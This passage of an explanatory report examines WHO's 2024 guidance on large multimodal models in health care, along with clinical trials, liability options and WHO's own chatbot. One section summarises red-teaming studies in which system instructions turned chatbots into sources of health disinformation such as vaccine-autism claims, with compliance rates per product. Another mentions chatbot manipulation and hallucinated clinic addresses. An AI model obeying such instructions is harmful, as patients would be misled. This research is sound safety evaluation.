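Some patients have probably benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credited AI Consult with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases could be real but too rare to show up in a comparison of treatment failures over two weeks.

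The Kano experiment gives another reason for caution about judging LLM advice from written notes. The LLM's comments led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and the workers overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also did not show that the revised plans treated the conditions detected by the tests more appropriately. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that reviewers who have only the written record may miss what a physician in the room can see, so the error reductions in the first Penda study are weaker evidence than they appear.

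In these trials, people who read the records judged them to be better and to contain fewer errors, but patients' health did not clearly improve. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and a stronger model might do more. But in Kano, giving the LLM the symptoms that the physician had noted closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. A better model may not help much if the clinician never asks the right question or does not act on the answer.

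### Deliberate health disinformation

A chatbot's claim that garlic can replace antibiotics is an error if the model hallucinated it, but disinformation if someone deliberately set the chatbot up to say so. Making the model more accurate does not solve the problem of disinformation, and a more capable model might write more persuasive falsehoods. The main defence is for the model to refuse such instructions, or for the company to block its output.

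In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues tested whether system instructions could turn five models into chatbots that give false health answers. They asked each chatbot ten health questions, twice each, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave disinformation every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers. The false claims included that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air, that diets cure cancer, and that 5G causes infertility.

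Later tests show better safeguards at some companies. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test in which six public chatbots each received 90 requests for disinformation. A third of the requests were direct and the rest indirect.

| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation, 30 direct requests | Disinformation, 60 indirect requests |
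|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

A tester who made only direct requests would have given Gemini a perfect score, which shows how misleading a narrow test can be. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had very different results, although both ran on models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The versions were not identical, but the gap suggests that the safeguards each company adds may matter as much as the underlying model.

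The problem found in 2025 may remain despite the perfect scores of ChatGPT and Claude. The earlier study tested the versions of the models that companies offer to software developers, while the later one tested the public chatbots. A company could protect its own chatbot well and still let a developer build a deceptive one on the same model. The later test also covered only English text, although the WHO had warned about audio and video too.

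Neither study measured how many people encounter such chatbots or believe them, so the studies show that disinformation is easy to produce with many models but not how much harm it does. Safeguards also don't always improve with time. When researchers made direct requests to earlier versions of these chatbots in 2023, ChatGPT and Bard, Gemini's predecessor, produced disinformation, while Copilot refused every time. By November 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini refused all such requests, and Copilot complied with almost half.

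## From the statement to the 2024 guidance and later practice

The companies behind those chatbots chose their own safeguards, and WHO had not said in its statement who should check them. WHO took up that question in the guidance it published on 18 January 2024.

### How WHO made the guidance

WHO relied on 20 experts from all its regions, who met every two weeks for about four months. Andreas Reis and Sameer Pujari, who had signed the June 2023 editorial announcing the group, led the work inside WHO. According to the annex of the 2024 guidance, the experts first mapped what LMMs might do for patients and health workers and what could go wrong. They then considered the risks to health systems and societies, searched the literature, and agreed on their recommendations by consensus. No member is listed as employed by a technology company.

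WHO produced the 2024 guidance much faster than the 2021 guidance, and the pace shows in its sources. Many of the 169 references are newspaper articles from 2023, and WHO overstated the findings of at least one study. It reported that a chatbot had "performed better than qualified doctors" in the Reddit forum comparison, and called the evaluators independent, although they had co-written the paper.

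The 2024 guidance cites neither the statement nor the editorial. WHO names its 2021 guidance as the basis, and the experts applied the six principles from it to the new models. WHO had named many of the same risks in the statement eight months earlier, but nothing in the 2024 guidance indicates that the statement shaped it. Both may have come out of the same work, since the guidance gives 26 May 2023, ten days after the statement, as the access date for many of its sources.

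At the launch, WHO officials put more weight on poorer countries than the statement had. Alain Labrique, WHO's director for digital health, told reporters that the last thing the agency wanted was for the technology to spread or amplify existing inequities (Adam, 2024, *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns*). WHO also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which companies rush to release products that are unsafe or do not work.

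### Who is responsible for what

The experts organised the guidance around a chain of three roles. A developer builds a general model, a provider turns it into a service, and a deployer puts it to use in health care. For the tool that drafts replies to patients at UC San Diego Health, OpenAI is the developer, Epic is a provider and the health system is the deployer.

In its 2024 guidance, WHO assigns duties to developers, providers, deployers and governments according to what each controls. Only the developer can choose the training data, and a hospital cannot repair a bad choice by using the model carefully. The provider may adapt the model to a purpose its developer never intended, and should face heavier regulation the further it departs from the original. The deployer knows the clinic and its patients, so it should refuse a tool that does not suit them, and be held responsible for the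 harm if it ignores a clear warning. Governments write the rules and enforce them.

One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT to the public. This makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but it also means that no hospital or ministry is there to reject the product. WHO suggests that developers who do not want their models used for health could block medical queries, or display a clear warning and direct users to proper help.

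Large technology companies had lobbied European officials to regulate risky applications but not the general models themselves, arguing that assessing the models would shift the whole burden onto developers. WHO rejected this argument because providers and users took no part in building the models and may not understand their limits. But the experts made no recommendation on whether regulators should assess every general model or only the largest, and they noted a concern that strict standards for all might entrench the few companies able to meet them.

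The guidance contains over 40 recommendations, according to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, a trade-press report. About two thirds of them are for governments. The table pairs each of the statement's concerns with one recommendation.

| Concern in the statement | Matching risk in the 2024 guidance | Who should act | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
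| Biased training data | Bias in the data, and advice unsuited to the setting | Developer, then deployer | Keep training data up to date and appropriate to the places where people will use the model |
| Errors that sound authoritative | False responses that users accept uncritically | Developer and provider | Governments could hold them responsible for false content that neither corrected |
| Training on data without consent | Privacy of training data | Developer | Assess the risks to people's rights before processing their data |
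| Weak protection of what users type | Privacy of data entered into a model | Government, developer and provider | Apply data protection rules to whatever users enter |
| Disinformation | False information and misinformation | Developer | Tell users that a machine generated the content |
| Commercialisation ahead of patient safety | Overestimated benefits and rushed releases | Government | Give a regulator the job of assessing and approving health uses |

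Of the risks WHO raises, its proposals address disinformation least well. WHO mentions that LLMs can write compelling disinformation, but most of its proposals deal with unintended falsehoods. A notice that a machine wrote the text helps a patient reading a chatbot's answer, but not someone who sees that text copied into a social media post without the notice.

### What WHO added in 2024

WHO also addressed problems that the statement had left out. One was automation bias, for which it recommended training health workers, and a related one was the loss of skills. A doctor who leaves routine decisions to a machine for years may no longer be able to overrule it with confidence, or to manage when the network fails. WHO also warned that physicians who consult a chatbot about hard moral choices could become worse at making them. It presented these as long-term possibilities and gave no measurements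 of skill loss from LMMs.

Chatbots may also manipulate people. WHO expects them to become more persuasive and more addictive, and cites the case of a man in Belgium with anxiety who killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversation with one. A single case cannot show how often this happens or what the chatbot contributed. One remedy WHO suggests is for governments to use consumer protection law to stop chatbots from using phrases such as "I think" or "I suggest", which encourage users to attribute human qualities to them.

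WHO devotes several pages to the power of large technology companies. Almost 70% of new AI doctoral graduates went into industry in 2020, up from about 20% in 2004, and industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A health system that depends on a company's model is vulnerable if the company stops maintaining it or updates it only for rich countries. WHO therefore wants governments to fund computing power and data sets that universities and smaller developers can use if they follow ethical principles.

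The most practical addition concerns liability. Suppose an LMM misses a patient's infection. The hospital may blame the provider, the provider may blame the developer's training data, and the developer may point out that a regulator approved the product. The patient, who has the least access to the evidence, could be left with nothing. WHO recommended that governments establish liability along the whole chain, and discussed three ways of doing it:

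- Under a presumption of causality, a patient shows that a company broke a relevant duty and that the AI probably played a part. The court then presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise.
- Under strict liability, companies and hospitals pay for harm from an error even if they took care. This protects patients, but could discourage the use of better models.
- A no-fault fund pays injured patients without deciding who was to blame, as some countries do for vaccine injuries.

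WHO took the first option from a proposed European Union directive. The European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. The first two options also depend on the patient learning that a model played a part in the decision, which is one reason it matters that hospitals tell patients when they use one.

### The case for requiring evidence first

WHO's demand for clear evidence before widespread use rests on an argument that it never set out in full. It can be reconstructed from the statement and the guidance:

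1. LLMs make errors that patients, and many health workers, cannot easily spot.
2. High exam scores and well-rated answers do not show that patients become healthier.
3. Widespread adoption is hard to undo, because staff lose skills and patients come to expect the tool. Harm on that scale could also turn people against tools that work.
4. Waiting for evidence costs less than adopting a tool that proves useless or harmful.

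Studies with the public and in clinics have supported the first two premises. The third is plausible but mostly untested. The fourth is the most doubtful, because it depends on what patients would have without the tool.

WHO estimates that the world will be short of 10 million health workers by 2030, mainly in poorer countries. For people with no clinic within reach, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice. A chatbot could be much worse than a doctor and still be better than no advice, in which case waiting for a trial would leave these people without help in the meantime.

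WHO acknowledged that LMMs might narrow the shortage, but only if they were "proven to be safe and effective". It worried that poor countries would spend money on LMMs instead of proven treatments. It also expected models to be less accurate for communities left out of their training data, and those communities often have no professional nearby to correct a mistake.

The harm done by delay depends on whether the tools work, which a trial would test. The second Nairobi trial took only about four months to enrol its patients and did not establish a benefit, so it gives little support to the idea that waiting has led to many deaths. But those patients already had a clinician, so the trial did not compare a chatbot with no care, the case in which the objection is strongest.

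A second objection comes from the guidance itself. WHO concedes that policy-makers may be unable to get the evidence they need on how widely to use LMMs until people are already using them. Taken literally, this makes the demand for evidence before use impossible to meet, because only use would produce the evidence.

The guidance describes how limited use under supervision could work. A regulator, such as the agency that already approves medical devices, assesses the product. The developer or provider has to prove that it performs as marketed, and WHO repeats its 2021 recommendation that the proof come from randomised trials, not just tests on existing data. Until the regulator approves a tool for supporting clinical decisions, hospitals should not experiment with it outside an authorised trial. Governments can also set up a regulatory "sandbox", in which a hospital tests the tool in its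 ordinary work with extra safeguards and oversight. Once a model is in large-scale use, independent auditors should publish its effects on different groups of people.

The 2024 guidance is stricter than the statement, which had left room for hospitals to run pilots as they saw fit. It is unclear whether WHO meant to end the pilots then under way. The guidance discusses drafting replies to patients as part of diagnosis and clinical care, but does not say whether a drafted reply counts as support for a clinical decision.

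The scheme resolves the circularity objection, at least for countries with capable regulators. WHO admits that sandboxes may suit only countries that formally regulate new health products and have data protection rules, and that regulating medicines already overwhelms agencies in poorer countries. The countries that could gain most from a useful tool are therefore the least able to test one this way. They could rely on trials from elsewhere, but a result from Nairobi may not hold in a rural district with no laboratory.

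Public chatbots are even harder to fit into the rules for medical devices. WHO cites a regulator's view that a general model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A company could then reach millions of patients without a trial, as long as it made no such claims. WHO also cites experts who think that chatbots giving medical advice probably do count as devices under European and American rules. It asked governments to identify products whose status is unclear, set common standards and ban products that don't meet them. That would be a sensible way to close the gap, but governments would have to act against products that their citizens already use every day.

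### WHO's own chatbot

On 2 April 2024, less than three months after issuing the guidance, WHO launched its own chatbot, S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health). It ran on GPT-3.5 and appeared as an animated figure that talked with users in eight languages about topics such as healthy eating, stress and quitting tobacco.

Journalists soon found errors in S.A.R.A.H.'s answers. Bloomberg reported in April that it had described the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab as still in clinical trials, although American regulators had approved it in January 2023. MIT Technology Review's *Why does AI hallucinate?* (2024) reported that S.A.R.A.H. also gave names and addresses for nonexistent clinics in San Francisco. One would expect the first error from a model with old training data. The second is a hallucination of the kind WHO had warned about, and could send a sick person to the wrong place.

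WHO had warned on its website that S.A.R.A.H.'s answers might not always be accurate. It described the tool as a prototype and invited researchers to help improve it. Labrique told Bloomberg that such technology was no substitute for a trained clinician. The tool's narrow purpose also makes WHO's use of it easier to defend, since poor advice about eating vegetables does less harm than a missed diagnosis.

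WHO had asked others to measure clear benefits before widespread use, yet it offered its chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., to the whole world without first showing that it improved anyone's health. A closed trial with a few thousand volunteers would have let researchers find the same faults. A disclaimer is also a weak safeguard by WHO's own reasoning. WHO had pointed out in its guidance that a disclaimer does not exempt an experimental clinical tool from medical device law. S.A.R.A.H. was not such a tool, but a warning that some answers may be wrong does little to help users who cannot tell which ones are.

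### What governments have done

The best figures on national policy come from a survey by WHO's European office, whose region extends into Central Asia. Of the region's 53 governments, 50 replied. The office's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025) reports that only four had a national strategy for AI in health, seven more were developing one, and 8% had liability standards for it.

AI use had moved faster. Half of the countries had introduced chatbots to inform and support patients, and 64% used AI to assist diagnosis, especially in reading images. Together, the figures imply that at least 21 countries had patient chatbots but no liability standards for health AI. General laws on negligence or faulty products might still help an injured patient in those countries, but a court would have to decide how they applied.

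When WHO/Europe asked governments what held back adoption, 86% named legal uncertainty, more than the 78% who named money. Clear rules on liability might therefore make hospitals more willing to buy AI tools, which weakens the common complaint that regulation only slows useful technology. About half of the countries had chosen priority areas for health AI, but only a quarter had set aside funds for them.

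These figures are a poor measure of how far governments have followed the 2024 guidance. The survey covered all health AI, including programs that read scans and have little to do with LLMs, and some of the chatbots may follow fixed scripts. A country could also have adopted liability rules for reasons unrelated to WHO. The survey does show that, nearly two years after the guidance, most governments in a comparatively rich region had not adopted liability rules, one of its central protections.

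### WHO's work since the guidance

In their June 2023 editorial, Pujari and colleagues called for several agencies to work together on AI for health. WHO has since joined the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization in a Global Initiative on AI for Health. WHO announced that the initiative's third meeting would be held in Hangzhou, China, from 16 to 18 September 2026 (*Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health*, 2026).

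Later that month, WHO (2026) published *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight*, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. Ethics review matters to the demand for evidence because, if hospitals may use unapproved tools only in trials, an ethics committee will often have to decide whether the trial can go ahead, and its members need to know what to ask about a model.

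WHO has also worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, on a tool for assessing new health technologies of any kind. WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026) set the tool's online release for 10 November. The tool guides officials through a structured process for judging a technology and choosing how to govern it, which WHO says many of them now lack the resources to do. This process is closer to what an overstretched ministry needs than another set of principles, though the ministry would still need staff to carry out the assessment.

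WHO promised in 2024 to update the guidance as the technology changed. WHO's *Artificial intelligence*, a page that lists its publications, dates the guidance 25 March 2025 but gives the same title and does not call it a revised edition. In 2026, WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* still listed it as current guidance. The January 2024 text cites nothing later than December 2023, so it predates the trials in Nairobi and the experiment in Kano.
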